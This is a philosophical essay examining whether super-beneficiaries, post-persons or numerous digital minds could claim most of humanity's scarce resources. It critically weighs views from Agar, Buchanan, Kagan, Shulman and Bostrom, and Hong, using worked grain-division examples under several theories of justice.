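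A quantity can increase without limit and still have a last threshold. There is no limit to how much a person can earn, but an income tax has a highest bracket. The fact that a tax has three brackets doesn't make a fourth likely, and to judge whether there is one, we would need to know why the government set the brackets where it did. Similarly, we need to know why sentience and personhood make a moral difference before we can tell whether anything further would.

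Agar thinks post-persons would be so bad for us that even a moderate probability of creating them gives us reason to hold back. But it is hard to get a probability of any size from two or three cases when we do not know what produced them. Those cases justify little more than taking a fourth status seriously.

Michael Hauskeller sees no sufficient reason to expect that radically enhanced humans would have a higher moral status. He regards "moral status" as mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that strike us as morally relevant. Rocks, for example, have no status because they cannot feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt them. If he is right, we should ask what could happen to a post-person that would matter in a way nothing that happens to a person does. Greater intelligence does not obviously provide an answer. According to *Weak transhumanism*, a paper on moderate and radical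 enhancement, J. Gray has argued that radical enhancement could even lower someone's moral status.

### Better moral agents

David DeGrazia tries to describe post-persons in more detail. In his example, they are impartial whenever morality requires it, judge correctly under stress, rarely suffer from weakness of will, and are very good at foreseeing the consequences of their choices. DeGrazia argues that these beings would have about as much reason to rank themselves above persons as persons have to rank themselves above animals. Terrill (2021) takes up this example in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*.

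A follower of Buchanan will object that persons and post-persons are both accountable for what they do, whereas animals are not. DeGrazia replies that animals are accountable to a small degree. For example, we expect a well-trained dog to come when we call and not to bite our friends. If accountability comes in degrees, the line between dogs and persons separates beings with a little of it from beings with a lot. Post-persons could draw another line between reliable moral agents and haphazard ones like us.

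Buchanan replies that DeGrazia's post-persons would be more morally admirable than we are but would not have a higher moral status. This seems right. If a saint and an ordinary sinner are in equal pain, a doctor with one dose of painkiller has no reason to prefer the saint. Buchanan also says that even the cleverest dogs are not accountable to any degree. A dog can learn what its owner dislikes without grasping that there is a reason not to do it.

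Finally, he presents DeGrazia with a dilemma. If status rises continuously with the capacity for accountability, then a human with more of this capacity than another has higher status, which hardly anyone believes. If status instead rises at a second threshold, DeGrazia must say where that threshold lies. The second option is less troubling, because nobody can say exactly when a child crosses the threshold of personhood either. It is harder for DeGrazia to explain why a second threshold would matter at all.

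DeGrazia thinks that people who accept a higher moral status for persons should accept a still higher one for post-persons, but he tentatively prefers to give up levels of status altogether. All sentient beings would then have moral status, and differences in their interests and capacities would justify treating them differently. There could be no super-patients on this view, so premise 1 would have to rely on super-beneficiaries alone.

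Terrill argues that the Kantian view commits its supporters to ranking post-persons above us. But he defines post-persons as radically enhanced persons whose moral status is higher than ours. Given that definition, we would of course have to recognize their status, and Buchanan can deny that any possible being would fit the definition.

### Status based on interests

The argument looks different if we replace the Kantian starting point with an *interest-based* account, on which a being with more or stronger interests has a higher moral status. Sparrow (2012) observes in *The Perils of Post-Persons* that such an account makes it easy to conceive of a status above ours. Some utilitarians distinguish persons from many animals on the ground that persons desire to go on living. Similarly, beings who were telepathic, lived for hundreds of centuries or felt pleasures we cannot imagine would have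 interests that we lack. Buchanan agrees that higher status follows from interest-based accounts, but rejects them partly because they draw no clear line between persons and animals. Sparrow does not see why this should comfort us when so many philosophers favor such accounts.

But higher status is easy to conceive here because it means little more than having more at stake. Suppose a drug would give Anna one more year and a long-lived being ten equally good years. The being has ten times as much to gain. If we also give it ten times Anna's status because it lives so long, and multiply the two, its benefit has a hundred times the weight of hers, but only because we have counted its longer life twice. Without the double counting, Sparrow's long-lived being is just a super-beneficiary, and we can settle whether it can exist by looking at the evidence about greater benefits.

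Sparrow thinks that a new threshold could also emerge on a Kantian account. We judge competent reasoning by what is normal among us, and we deny children full personhood even though they can reason to some extent. Creatures who lived for 100,000 years might think that we cannot hold a thought long enough to reason properly. But the comparison with children supports only the weaker conclusion that post-persons might be justified in excluding us from some decisions, not that we matter less. Adults do not let small children sign contracts or vote, yet few adults think that a child's pain or death matters less than their own.

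On Kagan's view, a being's moral status multiplies the weight of its interests, so a harm to a typical human is worse, as Lloyd explains, than an equally severe harm to a dog or cow. If this scale continued above humans, there could be super-patients, whose interests would count for more than equal human interests.

Suppose a human has a status of 1 and a post-person a status of 3. A doctor has one dose of a painkiller, which would spare the human 10 units of pain or the post-person 4. Weighted by status, the human's relief counts for 1 × 10 = 10 and the post-person's for 3 × 4 = 12, so the post-person should get the dose despite having less than half as much to gain. If the dose would spare the post-person only 3 units, its relief would count for 9, and the human should get the dose. Unlike a super-beneficiary, a being of higher status can have the stronger claim even when it would benefit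 less from the resource.

Kagan supports his view by imagining a human and a mouse with equally painful toothaches. He thinks it is more important to relieve the human. Lloyd agrees, but only because a toothache also stops a human from enjoying friendship or pursuing knowledge, so the human has more at stake. As a cleaner test, he imagines a human and a dog who stub their toes equally painfully. Neither expected the pain, it interrupts nothing important, and both forget it at once. Here he finds the human's pain no more important than the dog's. Other people may respond differently, and Lloyd admits that status might matter only for more serious harms. Still, his example weakens the case for a multiplier in the same way that McMahan's assumption of longer and happier lives weakened the evidence from his numbers.

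Kagan's account might also give humans a higher status among post-persons than one would expect. He holds that status depends partly on the capacities a being could have had, so a human with severe brain damage matters far more than an animal with similar abilities. If this also applies to capacities above the human level, an ordinary human who narrowly missed being enhanced would have some of a post-person's additional status. Terrill would resist this, since he thinks we do not give animals a higher status now just because someone might enhance them. The argument would also do less to raise our status if the post-persons were machines, because it is hard to see how any of us could have been a machine.

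### Protection and shares

Even if post-persons are possible, their higher status might not entitle them to more of the scarce resources that Premise 2 is about. Lloyd distinguishes Kagan's multiplier from a view on which status determines only the strength of a being's rights against harm. On one version, it is wrong to inflict *h* units of pain on someone unless doing so produces at least *m* × *h* units of pleasure, where *m* is proportional to the victim's status. If *m* is 1,000 for a person and 2,000 for a post-person, it takes twice as much pleasure to justify inflicting the same pain on the post-person. But we can't use this rule to decide which of them should get an unowned sack of grain when both are equally hungry.

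Lloyd thinks that many people's intuitions support unequal rights more firmly than the multiplier, though he rejects both views. Many would condemn killing a healthy human to save five others with her organs, but would allow killing a rabbit to save five rabbits. If he is right about these intuitions, unequal rights are the better-supported kind of higher status, but they give premise 2 less support. Agar includes both kinds in his definition, since he says that raising a being's status increases its entitlement to some benefits and reduces its liability to some harms. But he also says that the status of lower beings seems to protect them from harm better than it gets them benefits. If higher status worked the same way, it would protect post-persons from harm more than it would entitle them to benefits such as grain.

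Buchanan holds that persons would keep their current rights if post-persons existed, because we would still have the capacity to reason and to answer for our actions, on which he thinks our status depends. According to Sparrow, he accepts that post-persons might cooperate in ways too complex for us to join, and might therefore have additional civil and political rights. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, argues that Buchanan fails to answer the worry that such beings would harm ordinary humans. According to Terrill, Douglas suggests that moral status is a positional good, whose value to its owner depends on how much others have. McMahan's numbers illustrate how our status could lose value. Each of us would still have a right not to be killed, but 900 lives could override it instead of 1,000.

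A right that others can override a little more easily is still a strong right, and people who kept such a right would not automatically owe post-persons their food. Whether they owed it would depend on whether their present rights include a right to keep their food when someone of higher moral status is equally hungry.

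## From greater benefit to a claim on resources

Premise 2, that we would owe such beings most of our scarce resources once they existed, still needs a principle that connects a greater benefit with a greater claim. Theories of justice offer several such principles, and the same super-beneficiary could have a claim to nearly everything or to almost nothing, depending on which one we adopt.

### Sharing with one super-beneficiary

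Suppose that Anna, a human, has 100 units of grain to herself, and that her welfare is the square root of the number of units she has. She therefore has a welfare of 10. The square root reflects the fact that the first few sacks do her more good than the last few. Then Bel, a super-beneficiary, comes into existence, and the two have to divide the grain. Bel's welfare is ten times the square root of Bel's share. (We can assume for now that both welfares fit on one scale.)

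Utilitarians choose the division with the highest total welfare. If Anna gets *h* units, the total is √*h* + 10√(100 − *h*), which is highest when Bel has 100 times as much grain as Anna. Anna then gets about 1 unit and Bel about 99. The total is 100.5, but Anna's welfare falls from 10 to 1.

Anna keeps that unit only because the first grain she eats does her so much good. Suppose instead that her first unit kept her alive but added nothing to her welfare. The highest total with Anna alive would then be 99.995, whereas Bel alone could reach 100 by eating everything. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think that a simple utilitarian view, if everyone followed it, would have us transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we were no longer useful to them.

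A utilitarian can still claim to treat Anna and Bel as equals. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* (Steinbock 1978) quotes Peter Singer's principle that a difference in ability does not by itself justify giving less consideration to someone's needs and interests. Under this principle, we may not favor Bel for being cleverer, but Anna could still lose the grain to Bel, because Bel has more to gain from it and equal consideration gives more weight to the greater interest.

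Egalitarians who want equal welfare reach nearly the opposite result. They give Anna about 99 units and Bel about 1, which leaves each with a welfare of 9.95. Bel needs so little to reach that level that sharing with her barely lowers Anna's welfare.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to express this is to add up the logarithms of everyone's welfare, so that doubling a low welfare counts for as much as doubling a high one. Anna and Bel then get 50 units each. Bel's efficiency doesn't affect the division, since log(10√*s*) = log 10 + ½ log *s*, and the constant log 10 is the same however we divide the grain. Prioritarians could instead add up the square roots of welfare, which gives less priority to the worse off. Anna then gets about 18 units.

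On a *sufficiency* view, it matters most that everyone has enough. Suppose a welfare of 5 is enough. Anna needs 25 units of grain to reach it, and Bel needs a quarter of a unit. If we give them both enough and then maximise total welfare, all the remaining grain goes to Bel.

| Rule | Anna's units | Anna's welfare | Bel's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | 1 | 1 | 99.5 |
| Equal welfare | 99 | 9.95 | 9.95 |
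| Highest sum of logarithms | 50 | 7.1 | 70.7 |
| Welfare of 5 guaranteed first | 25 | 5 | 86.6 |

So Bel gets most of the grain under only two of these rules. If Bel's welfare is *k* times the square root of Bel's share, maximizing total welfare leaves Anna with 100/(1 + *k*²) units, while equalizing welfare leaves her with 100*k*²/(1 + *k*²). Making Bel more efficient therefore strengthens Bel's claim for a utilitarian but weakens it for an egalitarian.

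We can test the utilitarian rule on a case without any super-beneficiaries. Suppose Bel is an ordinary healthy human and Anna has an illness that makes each unit of grain do her a tenth as much good as it does Bel. Maximizing total welfare again leaves Anna with 1 unit. Few people would accept that her illness is a reason to take away nearly all her food, so benefiting more from a resource does not seem to be enough to give someone a claim on it. Equalizing welfare also has a drawback, since it produces a total of only 19.9 when 100.5 was possible. Someone who cares about both total welfare and equality might give Anna between 1 and 99 units, but would have no obvious reason to choose a figure near 1.

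Bel's claim is stronger if going without grain would hurt Bel badly. Suppose Bel is in agony without grain, at a welfare of −50, and each unit helps as much as before. Equal welfare now requires giving Bel about 34 units instead of 1. So egalitarians can dismiss most of the claims of a super-beneficiary who is merely capable of bliss, but not those of one who suffers intensely when deprived.

A super-patient would also get more grain than Bel if we equalised welfare. Suppose that Anna shares the grain with Cato, who gets the same welfare from each unit as she does but has ten times her moral status. If we count Cato's welfare ten times and maximise the total, Anna again gets about 1 unit. If we equalise welfare, they get 50 units each, because Cato needs as much grain as Anna to reach the same welfare.

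### Sharing with 999 others

Now suppose that Anna shares the 100 units with 999 digital minds instead of Bel. Each gets as much welfare from grain as she does, so none is a super-beneficiary. Maximizing total welfare, equalizing welfare and maximizing the sum of logarithms all require dividing the grain equally, which leaves Anna with 0.1 unit and a welfare of 0.32. Under equal welfare, she kept almost all the grain when she shared it with Bel, but here she keeps only 0.1% of it.

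Only the guarantee still helps Anna. If we first give her a welfare of 5, she keeps 25 units, and the other 999 minds get about 0.075 each. But if those minds are just like her, it is hard to see why she should have a guarantee that they lack, and giving all 1,000 a welfare of 5 would take 25,000 units when there are only 100.

With so little grain, we could bring only four of them up to a welfare of 5, leaving the other 996 with nothing. If we chose the four by lottery, Anna would have a 0.4% chance of being chosen, and total welfare would be 20 instead of the 316 that equal shares produce. If we instead lowered the guarantee until everyone could have it, each would again get 0.1 unit and a welfare of 0.32. A guarantee therefore protects Anna against large numbers only if it is reserved for her or for humans.

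### Property, bargaining and public money

All these rules ignore where the grain came from. On Nozick's entitlement theory, we must ask that first, because people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly or received from someone who freely gave or sold it to them. If Anna grew the grain on her own land, all 100 units are hers, however much Bel or the 999 would gain from them. Shulman and Bostrom grant that many theories that put duties and rights before good results agree. On such theories, giving away one's own possessions is admirable but not required, and redistributing other people's is wrong.

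This is a good reply to the claim that Bel may take Anna's grain, but it protects owners rather than humans as such. It would do nothing for a human with no property, and a digital mind that earned a fortune could keep it while that human starved. The reply is also less helpful with land, minerals and sunlight, which nobody made. Nozick held that people may take unowned things only if this does not leave others worse off, and newcomers could ask whether what our ancestors took has left them worse off.

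Contractarians hold that fair shares are the ones self-interested parties would agree to, given what each could get without an agreement. John Nash's standard rule is to choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would have had otherwise. If Anna and Bel would both have had nothing without an agreement, they get 50 units each. This matches the prioritarian result, because maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

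But suppose that, without a deal, Anna could keep 36 units by force and Bel could take none. Nash's rule then gives Anna about 76 units. If instead Bel could seize 36, Anna gets about 24. Their needs are the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to power. As Shulman and Bostrom note, a contractarian might therefore say that humans deserve a large share as long as we are much more powerful than digital minds. They object that this view comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. It would also offer humans little security, since our share would shrink if digital minds became more powerful than us.

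Even people who reject utilitarianism usually accept some public duties towards everyone in their society. Shulman and Bostrom think these ordinary commitments are enough to put humans' resources at risk. One of their examples is a tax-funded basic income for people whom AI has put out of work. If digital minds multiply quickly and have at least as strong a claim to this income as humans do, the money will soon run out. Equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards the much smaller amount that a digital mind needs. If the state instead directed the payments to wherever they did the most good, it might buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

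Equal votes raise a similar problem. If digital minds were citizens and made up a large majority, democratic principles would entitle them to control the government, including its welfare payments and property laws. Anna's ownership of the grain would then depend on rules that the digital majority could change. A state could avoid both problems by limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, but many people believe in reproductive liberty and would condemn similar limits on humans.

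Shulman and Bostrom are right that these problems arise even for people who are not utilitarians, but most of them arise because digital minds could be numerous. A single super-beneficiary would have one vote and receive one payment. It could ask for more because it would benefit more, but states do not normally give larger pensions to people who are better at enjoying them. Premise 2 therefore has the widest support when there are many digital minds, even if none of them is a super-beneficiary.

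### Taking the human side

Anna could defend a guarantee for humans alone by saying that we may favor our own kind. *The Human Prejudice* (Williams 2006) is the best-known defense of this idea. As Grau (2016) explains in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Williams believed that humans matter more *to us*, and that we need no deeper reason to favor them. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Williams did not believe that humans are more important from the point of view of the universe, since he thought that the universe has no point of view.

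Critics usually reply that the capacities that make someone a person, such as reason and self-awareness, should count instead. Williams asked why those capacities should matter more than others. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters too, because we also value that. Critics who say the capacities are simply better are, he thought, relying on the same cosmic scale of importance that humanists have to give up. But a critic can accept that there is no such scale. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a teaching outline on the essay, points out that people who deny that humans are more important also speak from a human point of view. Williams's argument puts the two sides on an equal footing but gives us no reason to prefer his.

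Julian Savulescu replied in *The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings* (2009) that favoring humans is like racism or sexism. Williams had distinguished them because racists tend either to discriminate without stating a reason or to invent one, such as a false claim about intelligence, whereas people openly treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason. Savulescu answered that racists could treat race just as openly. Grau objects that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might work. That may be a fair reading of Williams, but it does not help Anna, because we would not think any better of a racist's conduct if he openly gave race as his basic reason.

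Savulescu also changed the example of the fire. If we hear that the people in the building are permanently unconscious, we are much less willing to send every available rescuer, which suggests that personhood is what matters to us. In another of his cases, we discover that half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would probably not care much, and he concluded that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, not the biologist's, and that we would still regard our silicon neighbors as human. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

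Grau's reply makes partiality more attractive, but less useful as a defense of Anna's keeping the grain. If our everyday idea of humanity can include neighbors made of silicon, it might come to include digital minds who think, talk and live much as we do. Anna could then no longer cite being human as a reason to keep more grain than the 999.

Williams imagined aliens who are wiser than we are and conclude that the world would be better without us, or without our prejudices and some of our culture. He thought that people could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a small nation might defend its way of life against a larger one. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the question Williams considered the only one left to ask: "Which side are you on?" Singer answered that he would be on the side that does what is right. Savulescu thought that self-interest could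 justify resistance even if morality did not. Grau complains, fairly, that this changes the subject, since the question was whether resistance could be *morally* justified.

For premise 2, however, the comparison with the aliens is misleading. Anna can resist someone who wants to kill or brainwash her by appealing to her right not to be attacked, which a person of any species would have. But she can't appeal to that right against Bel, who is only asking for grain. We often think loyalty entitles people to defend their families, but not to keep a full barn while a stranger starves.

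In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) look for a version of partiality that does not resemble racism. They begin with a drowning case in which you can save either two strangers or your brother. Many people think you may save your brother, but hardly anyone thinks you may save one stranger instead of two because he is of your race. So a relationship must be valuable in some way to justify favoring anyone. One proposal is that partiality is acceptable if it helps people flourish. Pugh and colleagues find this too weak, because it would allow racial favoritism in a society where it happened to have that effect.

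They suggest that humans are connected by a shared history in which only our species developed the capacities that make us persons. To see how much this could justify, they imagine another fire, with an unconscious human who will never wake in one room and a benevolent alien in another. They think you must save the alien, who is a person. If both are persons, you may perhaps save the human. Partiality to humans therefore gives only weak reasons, which we may act on after meeting our duties to all persons. McMahan similarly thought that, even if species membership mattered, it could justify doing only "marginally more" for humans.

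In the grain example, we can represent partiality by giving Anna's welfare extra weight in the total. If we count it double, she gets 3.8 units when she shares with Bel and 0.4 when she shares with the 999. For her to get half the grain, her welfare would need ten times the usual weight against Bel and about 32 times against the 999. A modest preference for humans would therefore barely weaken premise 2 for a utilitarian.

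Governments do show much stronger preferences than that. Shulman and Bostrom note that states are generally more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. The two warn, however, that people once defended the oppression of many human groups on similar grounds, and ask whether favoring humans over digital minds would be akin to racial supremacy. One difference is that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat, and treating very different beings differently need not be discrimination. Shulman and Bostrom add that this argument does not apply to minds closely modelled on ours, and that it cannot justify giving less to super-beneficiaries or super-patients, whose differences from us make their claims stronger.

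Favoring one's own community would be easier to defend than favoring one's species. But a digital mind that had worked as someone's assistant for years could be closer to her than a human on the other side of the world. Even *Slandering Speciesism*, an essay sympathetic to human fellowship, concedes that if some members of a species could make agreements with us and claims on us, we would have to recognize the moral equality of all its members.

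The comparison with racial privilege is therefore most damaging where Anna most needs to appeal to partiality. Against Bel, she can appeal to equality or to being worse off, neither of which depends on her species. She cannot make these appeals against 999 minds who are otherwise just like her and just as hungry. If she claims 25 units because she is human, she is asking for a privilege based on a difference that does not affect how much anyone needs the grain.

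### Giving weight to groups

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to protect humans without assuming that their welfare counts for more. He starts from the premise that sacrificing humanity for greater total well-being is wrong. He then looks for an *axiology*, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, on which only well-being is valuable but replacing all of humanity with super-beneficiaries would still be worse.

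Hong supposes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's well-being. On most theories, replacing the human with the ten is an improvement. Total and average well-being both rise, and giving priority to the worse off does little to avoid this result. If we do so by adding up the square roots of each being's well-being, and the human's well-being is 1, the replacement raises the sum from 1 to 10 × √100 = 100. If replacing each remaining human also makes the world better, the best world has no humans in it.

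Hong proposes that we give priority to worse-off *groups* instead of worse-off individuals. We add up the well-being in each group and then apply to each total a function *g* that rises more and more slowly. The value of an outcome is *g*(*W*ₛ) + *g*(*W*ₕ), where *W*ₛ is the total well-being of super-beneficiaries and *W*ₕ that of humans. Once the super-beneficiaries as a group are doing extremely well, more well-being for them adds little value, so helping humans can be better even though it produces less well-being.

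In support, Hong describes a choice between a reserve that would save a population of 100 polar bears and a shopping mall that would give slightly more pleasure to each of 1,000 humans. The mall would produce more well-being, but many people think it would be worse to lose the bears. Hong suggests that they may care about the welfare of polar bears as a group, but acknowledges that they may instead value biodiversity for its own sake. Since either view could explain the intuition, the example doesn't show that the welfare of groups matters.

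How much humans get depends on *g*. Hong assumes that super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources, and that each group's well-being rises in proportion to its resources. If *g* is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources. If *g* is the logarithm, humans get half. The theory therefore rules out completely replacing humanity, but with the square root it still implies premise 2, that super-beneficiaries should have nearly everything. The only reason Hong gives for preferring one function to the other is that the square root is simple.

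When Anna shares with Bel, each group has one member, so Hong's rule is the same as ordinary prioritarianism. Anna gets 18 units with the square root and 50 with the logarithm. The rule departs from ordinary prioritarianism when she shares with the 999. If we count them as one group and Anna as another, she gets about 9 units with the square root and 50 with the logarithm, compared with 0.1 under an equal division. Hong thinks that someone who claims priority as "a minority of one" must be arguing in bad faith, but the shares are the same if we instead imagine a million humans and 999 million digital minds with a million times as much grain.

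This gives humans the protection against being outnumbered that they lacked, but it is hard to accept. With the logarithm, each human gets 1,000 times as much grain as each digital mind, although they are all alike in what they need and enjoy. If the larger group were humans of another race, we would call this a gross injustice. Hong would not give priority to every group, and suggests that a grouping matters when it helps to explain large differences in well-being. That would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but not from digital minds with lives like ours. He still thinks we should treat humans as a distinct minority among digital minds like these, and compares them with the Cantonese-speaking minority in China, whose schools and news channels seem to deserve some priority. A minority may well need its own schools, but this hardly justifies giving its members 1,000 times as much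 food.

Humans' share also depends on how many groups the digital minds belong to. If *g* is the logarithm and there are *n* groups of digital minds, humans get 1/(*n* + 1) of the resources. With 99 very different kinds of digital mind, humans would get 1%. In reply to a related worry, Hong says that we could not really turn every new mind into a separate group, because we would have to treat each group differently in social life. But if digital minds differ from one another as much as Shulman and Bostrom expect, there could be many groups without anyone inventing the divisions.

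Hong does not offer a full theory of groups. He thinks we should work out which groups matter partly by asking which divisions of resources seem right to us. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but we then cannot use the theory to show that humans should get a large share, because we would already have relied on that judgment to decide that humans are a relevant group.

He also considers a case in which a handful of kings and queens live splendidly and an enormous population has lives barely worth living. If *g* flattens out quickly enough, creating one more royal with a fairly good life is better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the larger group. This is a serious problem for some versions of the theory, but it doesn't arise with either function Hong uses to divide resources. With the logarithm, doubling any group's well-being adds the same amount of value, and one fairly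 good life would not double the royal family's well-being. With the square root, doubling the larger group's well-being adds more value than doubling the royal family's.

If a group's total includes its past members, whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else may also depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Hong accepts this because it helps explain why we might owe reparations to groups whose ancestors suffered. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* makes a similar objection to a theory that adds up the average well-being of different periods, and also shows that such a theory can rank an outcome as better even though the same people are all worse off. Hong's theory avoids this more serious fault when it uses group totals, because making everyone worse off lowers every group's total.

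Hong's theory has the odd implication that creating super-beneficiaries would not make the world worse, even if humans then had to give up 99.9% of their resources. To avoid saying that we can improve the world just by adding or splitting groups, Hong holds that outcomes containing different groups are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A world in which humans have everything is therefore incomparable with one in which they share it with super-beneficiaries. It also follows that creating super-beneficiaries would not make the world better, which Hong welcomes. Anyone who accepts his theory but still thinks the humans' loss is a reason against creating super-beneficiaries must look for that reason in what we owe to the people who would suffer it.

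## Agar's case that humans would lose without compensation

Super-beneficiaries or post-persons could have a claim to most resources without making humans poorer, because they might also invent and produce things, and a small share of a much larger stock could be more than humans have now. According to premise 3, this would not happen. Agar defends this premise in two ways. In *Humanity's End*, his fear is partly that posthumans would treat us badly, whereas in his later article he assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve.

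### Sharing a society with posthumans

In *Humanity's End*, Agar attacks "radical enhancement", which he defines in *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) as raising human attributes and abilities far above what is currently possible for humans. According to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010), he argues against four enthusiasts: the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, Bostrom, and the sociologist James Hughes. The dispute with Hughes bears most directly on premise 3, because Hughes thinks enhanced and unenhanced people could live together as equals.

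*Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a blog commentary on Agar's chapter, presents Hughes's view as a reply to Fukuyama. Fukuyama worries that liberal states can treat their citizens as moral equals because no group has a decisive advantage over the rest, and that radical enhancement would give some people that advantage. Hughes therefore wants to replace human rights with the rights of persons, whom he defines as self-aware beings with desires and plans for the future. Chimpanzees would qualify, and a posthuman would count no more than a human, because personhood in this sense has no degrees. *From Humanity to Posthumanity* (Falao, 2016) adds that Hughes's citizens would owe one another help in reaching their potential, even if that meant enhancing chimpanzees and dolphins.

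Agar doubts that posthumans would follow this ideal. Great apes already pass Hughes's test for personhood, yet we destroy their habitats, keep them in zoos and experiment on them. Hughes hopes that engineers will build empathy into machine minds, but Agar does not see how. Adding transistors to a machine increases its cognitive power, but there is no obvious equivalent for making it morally better. He also suspects that moral truths depend partly on human psychology, so beings with different minds might have different moral truths.

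He then considers two moral systems that posthumans might adopt. One is a social contract, which tends to favor equality among humans because each of us can obstruct the others, but posthumans would have less to fear from us. The second part of *Citizen Cyborg* (2011) gives Agar's comparison of humans with working dogs, which get food, shelter and attention for guiding the blind or finding drugs, but do not get equal rights. Posthumans might likewise reward us only for what we contributed, and our contribution would look smaller as they kept improving themselves.

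Agar thinks the other system, consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, would be slightly better for humans. The consequentialist Singer, for example, condemns much of our treatment of animals because they lose more than we gain. But Singer also thinks that a human has more preferences than a donkey, and accepts that some experiments on animals might be justified. Posthumans could reason the same way about experiments on us. Agar suspects that posthuman researchers might give our spoken objections no more weight than human researchers give a monkey's screeches.

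Agar presents these outcomes as possibilities and doesn't say how likely they are. He relies on precaution, and holds that defenders of radical enhancement must show that we can avoid such outcomes. In its strictest form, this idea would have us reject any policy that carries a serious risk, whatever its benefits. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, objects that banning enhancement might carry a serious risk too, such as failing to stop climate change, in which case the rule would forbid both banning enhancement and allowing it. In his later article, Agar says only that a moderate probability of a very bad outcome is enough, a claim that *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) challenges. That version avoids forbidding every option, but it requires some reason to think that the probability is moderate.

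### Tyranny or a just claim?

Shulman and Bostrom credit Agar with the argument about scarce resources, citing pages 164 to 189 of *Humanity's End*. Judging by Falao's page-by-page account, those pages contain no argument that posthumans would have a claim to most resources. They cover, in order, posthuman consequentialists who sacrifice humans for their own purposes, Agar's proposal to ban radical enhancement, and what enhanced people would lose by ceasing to live as humans do.

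In these pages, Agar compares letting posthumans exist with letting vampires exist. Vampires would see nothing immoral in harvesting human blood. He thinks posthumans would similarly assume moral superiority over us, and that humans may stop them from gaining this "moral high ground". The threat comes from a morality that ranks our interests lower, not from posthumans who ignore morality. The comparison leaves open whether that ranking would be correct. Agar doesn't clearly say that post-persons would be right to put themselves first until the later article, and even there he writes mostly about sacrificing people rather than sharing goods. Shulman and Bostrom's sentence about a "dominant claim to scarce resources" is best read as their own generalization of his idea.

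### What only humans value

Agar defends *species-relativism*, the view that members of one species may properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) gives the argument that humans should not pursue radical enhancement because they should do what honors their own values, and such enhancement may create beings of another species, whose experiences and ways of living lack value for us. Agar expects three kinds of alienation. People who enhanced themselves would lose touch with the commitments that made them who they were, parents would lose touch with their enhanced children, and we would lose interest in athletes whose feats no longer showed what humans can do.

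Falao objects that the argument is circular, because being human does not give someone a reason to remain human. Agar can answer that she already values her friendships and projects, which is reason enough to protect them. But this is mainly a reason for her not to *become* posthuman. It is a weaker reason not to create super-beneficiaries, because she could keep her friendships and projects even if a new super-beneficiary consumed most of the available grain.

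Species-relativism has more bearing on whether posthumans could compensate us. If what they produced had no value for humans, no amount of it would make up for what we had lost. Bostrom thinks we might enjoy a posthuman symphony that we could never write, and that posthumans might still enjoy our simpler music, as someone who loves Schoenberg can also like folk songs. Bronstein sides with Agar, and remarks that few humans enjoy picking lice out of one another's hair, as chimpanzees do. But that example concerns whether the more advanced species enjoys what the less advanced one does, while compensation depends on whether the less advanced species benefits from what the more advanced one produces. Dogs seem to benefit a good deal from central heating and veterinary medicine, which no dog could invent, and posthuman medicine could likewise cure us even if posthuman art meant nothing to us.

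People's attachment to being human may also increase the compensation they would need. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord cite an experiment in which people received a mug or a chocolate bar as a prize and could then swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord treat such results as signs of a bias towards the status quo, and suspect the same bias in opponents of enhancement. Agar replies that our attachment to our humanity is much stronger than anyone's attachment to a mug, and may make it rational to prefer a human life to an objectively superior posthuman one. If he is right, people who lost their way of life to posthumans would need more in return than an outsider might think, though some amount might still be enough.

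### Emergencies and opportunities

In the article, Agar leaves species-relativism aside and asks what post-persons could permissibly do to us. He begins with *supreme emergencies*, a term he takes from McMahan. If a reactor will destroy a town unless a few workers go in and die, Agar thinks it is acceptable to sacrifice them. Post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice ordinary persons before one another in such cases. But emergencies are rare, and Agar admits that if nothing else changed, the growth in productivity and scientific knowledge might make up for ordinary persons being sacrificed first.

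He therefore rests his case on *supreme opportunities*, in which sacrificing some beings would secure a great benefit for others. Humans routinely take such opportunities with animals, eating them because they are tasty and nutritious and subjecting them to painful and lethal experiments to learn about human diseases. We do not treat one another like this. Strict rules limit what researchers may do to human subjects, even when we believe that breaking those rules would bring great benefits.

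Agar offers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice a person for the benefit of others. The *non-relational* explanation is that a person has this protection because of her own characteristics, such as her ability to reason about what to do. She would keep it if post-persons were created, because their creation wouldn't affect that ability. The *relational* explanation is that she has the protection because nobody involved has a higher moral status than she does. She would then lose it as soon as post-persons existed, even though she hadn't changed.

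Agar prefers the relational explanation because of how we now treat beings of different statuses. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on rhesus monkeys to treat serious human diseases. In each case it seems permissible to sacrifice the lower being to benefit the higher one, so he infers that post-persons could permissibly sacrifice us to benefit themselves.

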